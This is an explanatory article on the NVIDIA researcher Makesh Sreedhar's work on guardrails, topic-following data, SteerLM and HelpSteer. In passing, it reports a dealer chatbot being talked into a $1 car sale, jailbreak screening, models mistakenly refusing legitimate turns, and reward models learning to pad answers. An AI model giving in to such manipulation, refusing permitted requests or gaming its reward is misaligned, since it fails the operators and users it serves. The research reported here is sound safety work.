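# Makesh Narsimhan Sreedhar: career and research on language-model alignment at NVIDIA

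## Education, posts held and university research

Makesh Narsimhan Sreedhar, who also publishes as Makesh Sreedhar, is a researcher at NVIDIA, the American maker of AI chips and software. Sreedhar works on guardrails, safety data and alignment for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The latest confirmation of the post is *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, August 2026), which lists Sreedhar as the third of five authors, all at NVIDIA in Santa Clara, California. The paper presents a small model that screens text and images for unsafe content.

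Alignment means training a language model to behave as its developers and users intend. In Sreedhar's papers, that mostly means being helpful, safe and obedient to stated rules. Developers start with a model that has already learned from a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, while a guardrail is a check or rule outside the model that limits what it accepts, says or does. A bank might use one to block questions about medicine from its chatbot's users. Often the check is a second language model, called a guard model, that labels the user's prompt or the chatbot's response as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example. Guard models usually work from a fixed list of harms, but Singh and colleagues point out that what counts as harmful varies a good deal between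 applications. Some newer guard models therefore accept a custom policy, a set of rules that the application's operator writes and supplies when the model runs.

### Montreal, Madison and NVIDIA

Sreedhar's earliest dated papers, from April and October 2020, list affiliations with Mila, the Montreal AI research institute, and the Université de Montréal. Mila now lists Sreedhar among its alumni, alongside both papers, but gives no degree or dates. The April paper, *Towards Lifelong Self-Supervision For Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation*, by Schmidt, Sreedhar and colleagues (2020), concerned models that convert one kind of picture into another, such as horses into zebras. It described a way to train them on several preparatory tasks, one after another, without losing what they learned from the earlier ones.

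By May 2022 Sreedhar was at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and writing with Junjie Hu, a language-processing researcher there. According to NVIDIA's author page, Sreedhar earned a master's degree at Wisconsin, working on machine translation and on answering questions that require several steps.

Sreedhar published a first paper with Christopher Parisien in November 2022, on dialogue systems that help users complete a task. It appears to have grown out of an internship at NVIDIA. The computer science bibliography dblp lists Parisien as a co-author of most of Sreedhar's later papers on guardrails, starting with the October 2023 paper on NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for building them.

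Sreedhar took a permanent post at NVIDIA after the internship. Publication dates do not reliably show when it began, because papers with a Wisconsin address came out in July and December 2023, before and after the NeMo Guardrails paper. An account on GitHub, the code-sharing site, carries the NVIDIA name and holds both the code for the Wisconsin translation work and the data for a later project on keeping chatbots on topic. On Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets, Sreedhar belongs to NVIDIA's organization and maintains at least one of its datasets.

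NVIDIA's author page lists Sreedhar as an applied scientist in its Dialog Research group, focused on model alignment and guardrails. The page is undated, so the title may be out of date. The profiles on these sites do not mention a first degree, any degree from Montreal, a start date at NVIDIA or a current job title.

### Feed2Resp: turning complaints into training data

Of Sreedhar's Montreal papers, *Learning Improvised Chatbots from Adversarial Modifications of Natural Language Feedback* (October 2020) bears most on his later career. He wrote it with Kun Ni, also of Mila and the Université de Montréal, and Siva Reddy, who was at Mila and McGill University and held a Facebook CIFAR AI Chair. The work was motivated by the difficulty of getting training data for chatbots. Chatbots of the time learned from recorded conversations between people, which were expensive to collect. Users write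 to a working chatbot for free, but most of what they write is poor training material. The conference version had a plainer title, *You could have said that instead*.

A year earlier Braden Hancock and colleagues had built what they called a self-feeding chatbot. It estimates how satisfied the user is with each reply. When the estimate falls below a threshold, usually 0.5, the chatbot asks the user what it should have said. It stores the answer as if it were the correct reply, and its developers add that text to the training data. The weakness is that many people give a hint or an instruction instead of a reply, such as "tell me what your favorite breakfast food is". Others put "you could have said" in front of their reply.

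The team's system, Feed2Resp, adds a step between collecting the feedback and training on it. One model, the generator, uses the feedback and the preceding conversation to rewrite the feedback as a reply. A second model, the discriminator, classifies a piece of text in the same context as feedback or a natural reply. The two are trained against each other, so the generator learns to produce rewrites that the discriminator classifies as natural replies. The team chose this indirect method because no collection of feedback paired with correct rewrites existed, and paying people to write one would have lost the advantage of using free feedback.

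The generator was BART, a text-rewriting model with 406 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), already trained to summarize news articles. The discriminator had only 16 million parameters. For training, the team mixed about 60,000 pieces of feedback with an equal number of ordinary conversation samples.

Three objectives shape the generator:

- **Self-reconstruction.** When the requested style is the one the sentence already has, the generator should return the sentence unchanged.
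- **Cycle consistency.** The generator rewrites a sentence into the other style and then back again, and the training penalizes any departure from the original. This is meant to preserve the meaning.
- **Style modification.** The generator scores better the more confidently the discriminator assigns the rewrite to the requested style.

The first two objectives reward leaving the text alone, while the third rewards changing it, and a good rewrite has to satisfy all three. Choosing a definite word at each position breaks the chain of calculations that a network uses to learn from its errors, so the team passed the generator's probabilities for all possible words to the next stage instead of a finished sentence.

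In one of the paper's examples, a user says pizza is a favorite food and asks what the chatbot's is. The feedback on the chatbot's answer is "you could have spoken about your favorite food", which Feed2Resp turns into "my favorite food is pasta."

The team checked 200 rewrites by hand. In 40% of them, the generator had to remove surplus words from an existing reply, and it got 68.7% of these right. Another 41.5% needed little more than copying or paraphrase, and it got 74.6% of those right. Only 18.5% required it to turn a hint into a real rewrite, and there, perhaps surprisingly, it did best, at 81%. These figures imply that about 73% of the rewrites were sound, leaving roughly a quarter of the new training examples faulty. In one of the odder failures, a user had asked for the Greek goddess of love and the feedback was "venus", but the generator wrote a sentence about a very good player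 who had appeared alongside the footballer Jürgen Klinsmann.

To find out whether such imperfect material still helped, the team trained two existing kinds of chatbot on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between crowdworkers with about 131,000 training examples. Both chatbots rank 20 candidate replies to a conversation rather than composing their own. The score is the percentage of cases in which the correct reply ranks first, and guessing would give 5%. The weaker chatbot had 23 million parameters and the stronger one 256 million. The team trained each one without feedback, with raw feedback, with feedback cleaned up by six hand-written text rules, and with Feed2Resp's rewrites. The test scores are averages over three runs.

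| Training data | Weaker chatbot | Stronger chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Human conversations only | 49.49% | 69.94% |
| With raw feedback | 49.97% | 68.48% |
| With feedback edited by rules | 49.85% | 68.83% |
| With Feed2Resp rewrites | 51.32% | 75.96% |

The earlier method, training on users' raw feedback, made the stronger chatbot worse and improved the weaker one by about half a point, less than the variation between runs. The rewrites helped the stronger chatbot most, by six points.

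It is harder to say how much of that gain came from the users. In the food example, the user supplied only the topic, and the generator added the pasta. BART had already been trained on a great deal of other text, and the experiment did not test replies it wrote without feedback, so part of the improvement may reflect its general fluency. The test also measured how well the chatbot ranked ready-made replies, not whether people found the improved chatbot better to talk to.

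Feed2Resp's technology is now dated. Its generator is about a tenth the size of a 4-billion-parameter model that Singh and colleagues described as compact in 2026, and current chatbots write their replies instead of picking them from a list. The use of one model to write training examples for another has dated much less, and Sreedhar's work at NVIDIA relies heavily on it.

### Translation and question answering at Wisconsin

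With Hu, Sreedhar moved from chatbots to the way a model takes in text. Translation systems usually split sentences into subwords, which are word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. If that vocabulary comes mostly from languages with plenty of data, words in other languages are split into many small pieces. In the data behind *Local Byte Fusion for Neural Machine Translation*, by Sreedhar, Wan and colleagues (2022), the average German word was split into 1.6 pieces and the average Lao word into 9.5. Bytes, the units in which computers store text, avoid this problem because only 256 of them are needed to cover every script. But a single character can take up to four bytes, so the sequences grow long and each byte means very little by itself.

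The paper tests two ways of combining neighboring bytes early in the network, before the model processes the whole sentence. The first merges bytes in blocks of one, two, three and four, roughly the possible sizes of a character, and learns how much weight to give each block size. The second uses spaces to identify words and, in the first layers, relates each byte only to other bytes of the same word. The team trained models to translate seven languages into English and scored them with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The block method averaged 19.9 and the word-based method 19.7, compared with 18.6 for a plain byte model and 19.2 for a subword model.

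Lao was the exception. Subwords had broken it up more than the other languages, so it had the most to gain from the block method, but the subword model scored 9.2 on it and the block method scored 6.4. The team had only 2,700 Lao training sentences and suspected that byte models need more than that to learn which bytes belong together.

The advantage of bytes was clearer when a model was tested on a language absent from its training. When trained on a larger related language, such as Turkish for Azerbaijani or Czech for Slovak, the block method scored an average of 10.6 and the subword model 4.0. Much of that gap arose because the subword vocabulary came from the larger language alone, which left between 24% and 48% of the pieces in the smaller language unknown. A score near 10 still indicates a poor translation, and the byte models also took longer to translate than the subword models. For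 Sreedhar and colleagues, the case for bytes was therefore strongest where a system has to adapt to new material and weaker where a suitable vocabulary already exists.

The second project with Hu dealt with multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one passage. To say where the director of a film was born, for example, a system has to find the director's name in one text and the birthplace in another. An earlier system, Path-FID, wrote out a reasoning path, made up of passage titles and key sentences, before giving its answer. Ramesh, Sreedhar and Hu (2023), in *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA*, found that this path was often wrong even when the answer was right. Researchers call this disconnected reasoning. It undermines the purpose of showing the path, because a reader who checks the cited passages will not find support for the answer there.

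Their remedy, SeqGraph, shows the model how the passages connect. When a passage mentions a person, place or work that has its own passage among those supplied, the system links the mention to that passage's title. A text model reads each passage through its first few layers. A second network, built for data made up of linked points, then passes information along the links, and the system adds the result to the text model's internal representation of the linked names. The text model's remaining layers process this combined representation, and the model writes out the route and the answer as one sequence. SeqGraph adds at most 4% to the number of parameters.

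On HotpotQA, a standard set of such questions, the larger version of SeqGraph gave the exact right answer 66.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Path-FID. The gap was wider on MuSiQue, a harder set whose makers had tried to remove shortcuts, where SeqGraph scored 46.0% and Path-FID 42.3%. On MuSiQue's test questions, SeqGraph beat the best previous one-stage system by 17 points and the best two-stage system by 5, measured by word overlap with the correct answer.

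The routes improved less than the headline result suggests. On HotpotQA, the larger SeqGraph identified exactly the right supporting sentences in 63.2% of cases, up from 61.5%, so more than a third of its routes still contained an error or omission. The setting was also relatively easy, because the model was given the relevant passages mixed with irrelevant ones and did not have to search for them, and Wikipedia's hyperlinks supplied the connections. Ramesh and colleagues note that, for other text, existing software could identify the names and link them to Wikipedia.

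Another paper from the Wisconsin years, *The Cost of Compression* (Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2023), measured how much factual knowledge language models lose when developers shrink them. It found that this knowledge declines rapidly once more than half of a network's connections are removed. The paper gives the author's name as "Makesh Sreedhar", and dblp does not list it under the longer name, but it shows the same university account as the papers with Hu, so there is little doubt that this is the same person.

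## Dialogue systems and NeMo Guardrails

During his internship at NVIDIA, Sreedhar worked on chatbots that carry out a set task, such as booking a ticket or checking a bank balance. The developer of such a system usually lists the things a user might want, called intents, and gives each a short label such as "check_balance". A classifier trained on many labeled messages assigns one of these labels to each new message. It can only assign labels that were in its training data, so every new kind of request requires more labeling and training.

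### Canonical forms

In *Prompt Learning for Domain Adaptation in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Sreedhar and Parisien (2022) replaced the labels for users' requests with canonical forms, short phrases in ordinary language that state what a message asks for. The label "check_balance" became "check balance in bank account". A language model writes the phrase instead of picking a label, so it can describe kinds of requests it wasn't trained on. After learning "buy flight roundtrip tickets", it can describe a request for a return trip by bus as "buy bus roundtrip tickets". The researchers wrote the phrases by hand and scored the model by matching its output to the nearest phrase on their list.

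They used a technique called p-tuning, leaving the language model frozen and training only a small network of 14 million parameters. This network produces 100 lists of numbers that stand in for words at the start of the prompt. Training adjusts these lists until the frozen model writes the right phrase. This takes much less computation than retraining the model itself, which had 5 billion parameters in its largest version.

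To see whether the method worked on new subjects, Sreedhar and Parisien trained the model on flight bookings and other tasks, but not bus bookings, and then tested it on bus bookings. At first the largest model's accuracy was only 0.21, because it associated the word "tickets" with flights, and people booking buses also ask for tickets. It had learned this association from the canonical form for finding a one-way flight, "search tickets for flight one way". Changing the phrase to "search for flights one way" raised accuracy to 0.787, and adding ten examples of bus requests raised it to 0.942.

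The score of 0.787 slightly overstates performance on a new subject, because the researchers found the faulty phrase by looking at bus requests. A developer starting on a new subject would not know which phrase to fix. Examples are the safer remedy, because ten of them raised the smallest model's score from 0.08 to 0.76 even with the old wording.

The training data covered nothing similar to smart-home commands, and the largest model scored 0.022 on them without examples, which is close to guessing. Its score rose to 0.75 with ten examples and 0.87 with fifty. Canonical forms can therefore help a model apply what it knows to a similar subject, but a very different one still requires labeled data, though the amount can be modest. With 30 examples per intent, the smallest model scored 0.84 on a standard set of task conversations, compared with 0.773 for BERT-Large, a conventional classifier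 of similar size.

### One message through NeMo Guardrails

A year later, in *NeMo Guardrails*, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) presented an open-source toolkit that sits between the user and a language model and applies the developer's rules to the conversation. The paper describes canonical forms as a key mechanism of the system and cites Sreedhar and Parisien for the idea. Unlike the 2022 method, the toolkit needs no training, because the model learns the canonical forms from examples in its prompt.

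Developers write the rules in Colang, a language that mixes English with elements of the programming language Python. A Colang file contains sample user messages with their canonical forms. It also contains flows, which set out what should happen after a given kind of message. One of the paper's examples is a chatbot that answers questions about a US jobs report. If a user asks it how many people were unemployed in March, and the developer has switched on the safety checks, the message passes through these steps:

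1. The toolkit sends the message to a language model with a yes-or-no question about whether it would lead a model to break moderation policies. A yes stops the exchange, and the user gets a standard notice.
2. The toolkit finds the five stored messages most similar to the new one and puts them in a prompt with their canonical forms. One is a question about long-term unemployment, with the form "ask about household survey data". The model uses these examples to write a canonical form for the new message, in this case probably the same one.
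3. If the developer has written a flow for that form, the toolkit follows it. Otherwise the model proposes the next step by analogy, so a flow for booking bus tickets can serve as a pattern for booking a flight.
4. The model writes the reply that the step calls for, here an answer drawn from the report.
5. If the flow includes a fact check, the toolkit asks the model whether the report supports the answer. When it does not, the toolkit deletes the answer and tells the user that it does not know. A final check asks whether the reply is legal, ethical and harmless.

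The same mechanism can stop a chatbot from discussing politics. The developer writes a flow in which a political question leads to the step "inform cannot answer", and the model then writes the refusal.

The second step matters because a wrong canonical form can trigger the wrong flow. Rebedea and colleagues tested it on 231 banking messages covering 77 intents. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produced exactly the expected form 77% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo often worded the same request differently, so its score rose to 73% when the toolkit accepted near matches. With only one stored example per canonical form, text-davinci-003's score fell to 50%.

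The team tested the moderation checks on 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts. Text-davinci-003 refused only 24% of the harmful prompts by itself. Checking both input and output raised this to 97% but also blocked 5% of the helpful prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo already refused 93% of the harmful prompts, so there was less room for improvement. The checks raised its figure to about 99% and blocked 2% of the helpful prompts.

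The evidence on made-up answers is more limited. The toolkit checks for them by having the model answer the same question several times and looking for disagreement. The team tested this on 20 questions with false premises, such as one about the founding of an undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico. Text-davinci-003 never detected the false premise by itself, while the check caught 70% of the cases. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the paper reports a rise from 65% to 95%, though its appendix gives the gain as 25 points, a difference of one question.

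NeMo Guardrails calls the model three times in sequence to write the canonical form, choose the next step and compose the reply. As a result, a guarded reply took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as an ordinary one. Each safety check adds another call. Rebedea and colleagues advised developers not to rely on the toolkit alone, particularly for safety, and to combine it with a model whose training already discourages harmful answers.

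Much of the toolkit's later development has gone into faster screening. As of November 2026, the newest version in NVIDIA's *Release Notes* is 0.24.1. NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* describes two engines. LLMRails runs full Colang dialogues, as in the 2023 design, while IORails runs quick checks on inputs, outputs and the use of tools. Version 0.21.0 introduced IORails, which ran checks for harmful content, off-topic requests and jailbreaks in parallel, according to that version's *Release Notes*. The toolkit now has 36 built-in guardrails with 86 kinds of check, and NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* lists 67 of those checks as working in IORails without Colang. NVIDIA reports that running five guardrails in parallel adds about half a second and improves compliance with an operator's policies by roughly half.

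Two versions of Colang remain in use, and NVIDIA's *Colang 2.0 Guide* still describes the newer one as a beta. NVIDIA names Lowe's, the American home-improvement chain, as one of the companies that have deployed the toolkit.

### Turning old conversations into rules

Traian Rebedea, joint lead author of the NeMo Guardrails paper with Razvan Dinu, became a regular co-author of Sreedhar's, as Parisien already was. dblp lists seven small-team papers that Sreedhar wrote with Parisien through the end of 2025, and Rebedea co-wrote six of them. The papers list Parisien and Rebedea at NVIDIA without job titles. Parisien and three others also wrote the company's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), which explains how NVIDIA looks for potential harms from advanced models and reduces them.

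Systems like NeMo Guardrails need someone to write their flows. Many companies already have records of their staff's conversations with customers, which contain the same information in a messier form. In *Unsupervised Extraction of Dialogue Policies from Conversations*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2024) developed a method for recovering a dialogue policy, the usual order of steps in a task, from such records. They suggest that designers could use the result as a first draft for Colang flows.

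The method first assigns a canonical form to every customer and agent turn. Text-davinci-003 labeled 200 customer-service conversations, and the team p-tuned a smaller model on those labels to label the rest. Because a model may word the same request in several ways, such as "request order progress" and "inquire location of order", a clustering program groups similar phrases and replaces each with the most common one in its group.

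Each conversation is now a chain of standard phrases. The method merges all the chains for a task into a graph, where each phrase is a point, with an arrow to every phrase that followed it. An arrow's weight, *w*, is the number of times that transition occurred. The policy is a path from the most common opening phrase to the most common closing one.

The team scored each path *P* by its least frequent transition, *F(P)* = min *w*, and picked the path with the highest score. Suppose one path has transitions that occurred 90, 80 and 5 times, and another has transitions that occurred 40, 35 and 30 times. The first has the higher total, but few conversations made its last transition, so the rule picks the second, which scores 30 rather than 5. On one of the two datasets, this rule achieved a BLEU score, which measures word overlap, of 27.9, compared with 19.3 for picking the path with the highest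 total.

A single path leaves out less common turns in a conversation. For example, when the chatbot asks for an account number, most customers supply it, but some have forgotten it and need help recovering the account. To find such digressions, the method searches each point on the main path for next steps that differ in meaning from the usual one. It then traces the best route from each of these steps to the end and keeps the routes that are different enough from the main path.

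The main comparison was with GPT-4 Turbo, which was given the same labeled conversations and asked to write the policy. The graph method did slightly better on both datasets, by about 1.5 BLEU points. The team also counted how many steps of a real conversation appeared in the policy in the same order, allowing gaps. In the first dataset, where conversations averaged 19.1 turns, the graph method matched 6.1 turns and GPT-4 Turbo matched 5.6. Sreedhar and colleagues take the results to mean that the policies can correctly handle about a third of interactions, which is generous because matching a third of the turns in a conversation does not mean completing a third of the tasks.

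Human annotators then matched the policies to 50 conversations from five tasks. They used 73% of the steps in the graph's policies and 69% of those in GPT-4 Turbo's. The share of each conversation covered was 66% for the graph and 65% for GPT-4 Turbo. The results for individual tasks are less favorable to the graph, which scored higher on booking appointments and finding hotels but lower on the other three. The average over all five is 0.51 for the graph and 0.52 for GPT-4 Turbo. This near tie is unsurprising because the team deliberately included two tasks that suited each method.

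The better argument for the graph is that a designer can see where a policy came from, adjust its length and decide which digressions to include. The graph also gives the same result regardless of the order of the conversations, which prompting a language model does not guarantee. Its weak point is the labeling. A manual check found that the model correctly identified the user's intent only 70% of the time and the agent's intent 87% of the time. Sreedhar and colleagues say an expert should inspect any policy before a company uses it.

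### CantTalkAboutThis

Flows give a developer tight control, but writing them means learning Colang. Many developers instead describe the chatbot's job in a paragraph of instructions and rely on the model to follow them, which it often fails to do. In one well-known case, a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a car for $1.

*CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea et al., 2024) describes a skill that chatbots lacked, topic-following, which means keeping a conversation within the subjects the operator allows. Most training data taught chatbots to answer requests, and the exceptions were mainly harmful ones. But an airline may not want its booking assistant to discuss even a harmless question about beaches. The team therefore built a dataset to teach models when to decline. Sreedhar is listed first on the paper and in dblp, but the ACL Anthology's author page for *Makesh Sreedhar* lists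 Rebedea first.

Language models wrote nearly all of the dataset. GPT-4 Turbo produced 60 scenarios in each of nine fields, including health, banking, travel and taxes, and wrote detailed instructions for a chatbot in each scenario. A model then wrote two complete conversations per scenario that followed the instructions, for a total of 1,080 dialogues averaging about 21 turns.

Finally, for every dialogue, the model wrote five distractors, which are user questions meant to draw the chatbot off its subject, and chose where to insert them. For example, after a flight booking, the user asks how to get a pilot's license. The chatbot's correct response in the training data is a fixed statement that it can only answer questions related to the scenario. The team made one version of the conversations and distractors with GPT-4 Turbo and another with Mixtral, an open model with less restrictive terms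 for commercial use.

The team fine-tuned a 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. It left banking conversations out of the training data and used them for the test. Two specialists in dialogue systems also wrote about 100 distractors by hand for 20 of the banking conversations. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of distractors a model turned away with the share of its refusals that were correct.

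| Model | Distractors by GPT-4 Turbo | Distractors by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.815 | 0.675 |
| Mixtral | 0.642 | 0.090 |
| NVIDIA 43B, before fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.179 |
| NVIDIA 43B, fine-tuned on GPT-4 Turbo data | 0.993 | 0.840 |
| NVIDIA 43B, fine-tuned on Mixtral data | 0.938 | 0.870 |
| Llama 3 8B, before fine-tuning | not reported | 0.278 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on Mixtral data | not reported | 0.885 |

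After fine-tuning on a small dataset, an 8-billion-parameter model performed much better than GPT-4 Turbo. Fine-tuning also made the 43-billion-parameter model more consistent in long conversations. Before fine-tuning, that model engaged with 22% of distractors placed at the first turn and 86% of those at the ninth. Afterward, it engaged with no more than 2% at any turn tested.

However, the scoring somewhat favored the fine-tuned models. The team identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I am sorry" and "related to the scenario", which came from the refusal in the training data. The other models were instructed to use a similar sentence, but a model that steered the user back to the subject in its own words could be marked as failing.

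Every model in the table that was tested on both sets did worse on the human distractors than on the synthetic ones. The paper attributes this to the kinds of distractors in each set. Two-thirds of the synthetic ones leave the permitted subject, but only a third of the human ones do. The rest break instructions about the order of the conversation, its tone or particular forbidden subjects. In a scenario about closing a bank account, the synthetic distractor asks about trends in digital payments, while the human one asks how many pending transactions the customer has, which is much closer to the task. A bank clerk might answer that question, so some of the lost points may reflect disagreement about what counts as off-topic. Sreedhar and colleagues call such judgments highly subjective.

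On the human test, the 43B model trained on Mixtral's data caught 95% of the distractors, compared with 75% for the version trained on GPT-4 Turbo's. But it was also stricter with legitimate turns, refusing 3.3% of them, compared with 0.5% for the other version. For a bank with many customers, the rate of mistaken refusals could matter as much as the share of distractors caught.

The training also raised the 43B model's score from 0.50 to 0.69 on RuLES, which tests whether models obey simple rules in games and security tasks. The fine-tuned model identified 97 of 100 dangerous prompts, up from 93 before training, but the team gave it a more detailed prompt with examples, which may explain part of the gain. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, it roughly matched Llama Guard with an F1 of 0.54, but more than half of the messages it flagged were false alarms. These results suggested that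 a model trained to respect an operator's limits could also apply a written safety policy. NVIDIA later used the topic-following data in its guard models.

Other researchers have since worked on the same problem. Yunis, Huo and colleagues, in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, study how to make a model reject all requests outside its intended purpose, including harmless ones such as writing a poem. *EnSToM* (2025) steers a small model while it runs instead of fine-tuning it. The method varies the steering strength with the model's uncertainty about the input and needs relatively little data.

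## Human ratings and the training of NVIDIA's language models

Staying on topic is a narrow skill that a developer can usually check in a chatbot, but it is harder to say what makes one explanation or story better than another. Sreedhar worked on that problem with other NVIDIA colleagues, mainly Oleksii Kuchaiev, Zhilin Wang and Yi Dong. On the group's three main papers, Dong or Wang is the first author and Kuchaiev is the last. Sreedhar is listed third of five authors, fifth of eleven and eighth of nine.

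The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores a response by how much people would probably like it. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Unlike NeMo Guardrails, RLHF changes the model itself.

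### SteerLM

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, objected that RLHF is complicated to run, because the system has to write and score new responses throughout training. It also usually boils people's preferences down to a single score, so a user can't ask the finished model for a funnier or more formal answer. SteerLM replaces the reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning, in four steps:

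1. A rating model learns to predict the ratings that people gave in Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection of 48,800 conversations. The team used seven ratings, including quality, helpfulness, humor and toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 9.
2. The rating model labels more data, including about 349,000 conversations from a collection by the AI company Anthropic that had no such ratings. It also relabels Open Assistant, which evens out differences between strict and lenient raters.
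3. A second model, the writer, learns to produce a response *y* from a prompt *x* and a list of ratings *v*. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability *P(y | x)*, while SteerLM raises *P(y | x, v)*. Bad responses are therefore useful too, because the writer learns them as examples of low quality.
4. The writer answers the training prompts with quality set to 9. The rating model scores these answers, and the writer trains on them with the scores they received.

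After training, whoever runs the model chooses the values for attributes such as humor. When the team asked "What's a good way to spend a day?", the model gave a long list of activities with humor set between 0 and 3, and answered "By spending it with you, of course!" with humor set to 9.

The toxicity setting had a smaller effect. On 100 prompts from a set of attempts to provoke bad behavior, raising it from 0 to 9 increased the average toxicity score, as measured by an automatic detector, from 0.063 to 0.104. Dong and colleagues thought this setting could help game makers write unpleasant characters, but acknowledged that people might abuse it. They suggested restricting some settings, but argued that developers should be able to adjust a model's values rather than accept fixed ones.

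The team compared SteerLM with other chatbots on 80 questions, using GPT-4 and 12 human volunteers as judges. GPT-4 gave the 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model 104.2% of the points it gave ChatGPT 3.5. An open 30-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF got 94.2%. The volunteers, who had university educations and coding backgrounds, ranked answers from three models without knowing which model wrote each answer. Their rankings gave SteerLM a chess-style Elo rating of 1040, compared with 981 for ChatGPT 3.5 and 977 for Guanaco, an open 65-billion-parameter model.

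The margins of error in the human ratings overlap widely, at 951 to 1126 for SteerLM and 897 to 1070 for ChatGPT 3.5, which weakens the evidence that people preferred SteerLM. SteerLM's answers were also about 60% longer than ChatGPT's, and GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher. The team also did not train the same 43-billion-parameter model with RLHF, so differences between the underlying models may explain part of the gap.

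A test of the separate steps gives better evidence that the ratings helped. The 43-billion-parameter model got 79.7% of ChatGPT's points when fine-tuned on Open Assistant without ratings. Adding people's ratings raised this to 96.2%, and later replacing them with the rating model's predictions raised it to 102.7%. The fourth step added only half a point, and the group dropped it from its next project.

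### HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

Open Assistant's ratings for humor and creativity are little help in judging whether an answer is correct. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) treated correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness as more useful qualities to rate. They included verbosity because people often prefer longer answers, and a model trained on simple preferences can learn to pad its responses.

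About 200 people in the United States, hired through the data company Scale AI, rated responses from 0 to 4 on each quality. They first had to pass a test on 35 sample responses. Many of the prompts asked for a summary or rewrite of a supplied text, tasks that Open Assistant covered poorly. Helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness but only 0.26 with verbosity.

The team trained Meta's Llama 2 70B with SteerLM on these ratings and Open Assistant's. It scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions graded by GPT-4. The same base model trained with RLHF on Anthropic's data scored 7.21 and needed about five times as much computation. This comparison was fairer than the earlier one, although the two versions were still trained on different data. Volunteers preferred the SteerLM version in 62.9% of comparisons.

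Verbosity was easier to control than complexity. Turning up verbosity raised the average response length from 422 to 1,125 characters, but turning up complexity raised the reading level only from US grade 8.5 to 9.1.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) designed the next dataset, *HelpSteer2*, mainly to train better reward models. They kept the five qualities but had several people rate each response. They also used a wider range of models to write the responses and took most prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

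| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated responses | 37,120 | 21,362 |
| Raters, all in the US | about 200 | about 1,000 |
| Raters per response | 1 | 3.4 on average |
| Agreement on helpfulness | not reported | 0.791 |
| RewardBench score with Llama 3 70B | 66.1% | 88.8% |

The agreement figure is a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For helpfulness, it started at 0.465. Clarifying the instructions, removing unreliable raters and keeping only the three closest ratings for each response helped raise it to 0.706. The team then dropped responses on which raters still disagreed strongly, which raised it to 0.791. The final dataset excludes about half of all the ratings collected, so the agreement partly reflects this filtering. Agreement remained much lower for coherence and complexity, at about 0.43 each.

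RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, so guessing would get about 50%. When HelpSteer2 was released in June 2024, a reward model built on NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B scored 92.0%, the best result on the main leaderboard. The first HelpSteer had no RewardBench score at its release. When the team tested it in 2024, a Llama model trained on it scored a surprisingly low 66.1%, below the same model trained on Open Assistant or Anthropic's data. The improvement with HelpSteer2 fits the team's view that consistent ratings matter, but the prompts and responses had also changed.

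Wang and colleagues also argued that ratings carry more information than comparisons. A reward model trained on comparisons usually predicts people's choice from the difference between two scores, *r(A) − r(B)*. Adding the same amount to every score for one prompt leaves that difference unchanged, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt may be no better than one that scores 2 on another. Ratings on a fixed scale avoid this problem.

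The paper also introduced SteerLM 2.0. The original method trained a writer on responses labeled with ratings, but did not directly enforce that new responses earn the ratings requested. The new version uses Bayes' rule:

*P(y | v, x) ∝ P(v | x, y) × P(y | x)*

The reward model estimates the first term on the right, the chance that response *y* would earn ratings *v*. An ordinary language model estimates the second, how likely the response is regardless of its ratings. The writer produces ten responses to each prompt, and training shifts it toward those the formula favors.

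SteerLM 2.0 scored 8.28 on MT Bench, compared with 8.13 for RLHF on the same base model. But RLHF did better on AlpacaEval, a set of mostly simple requests, by 33.2 to 29.9. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without reinforcement learning, did best on Arena Hard, where many questions involve coding. These results suggest SteerLM is one good option among several. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports a less favorable result, in which a version of SteerLM drifted far from its starting model, but that version differed from NVIDIA's recipe.

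### The return to comparisons

After SteerLM, NVIDIA's work moved toward RLHF, although an October 2023 headline at the technology site TechTalks had suggested that SteerLM "could be the successor to RLHF". *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that reward models trained on ratings did about as well on RewardBench as those trained on comparisons, and that combining the two raised the score to 93.7%.

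For the next dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions compared 40,476 pairs of responses. These included pairs on science and programming and pairs in 13 languages other than English. Sreedhar is not an author of the paper. By then the best reward models scored above 95% on RewardBench, and Wang and colleagues considered the test obsolete. It also had flaws that could give away the answer, such as formatting correct math solutions differently from incorrect ones.

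Researchers still use the older work. *ORBIT* (2026) uses HelpSteer to test a way of steering several qualities at once, and *Steerable by Design* (2026) includes a SteerLM-style fine-tuned model among its baselines.

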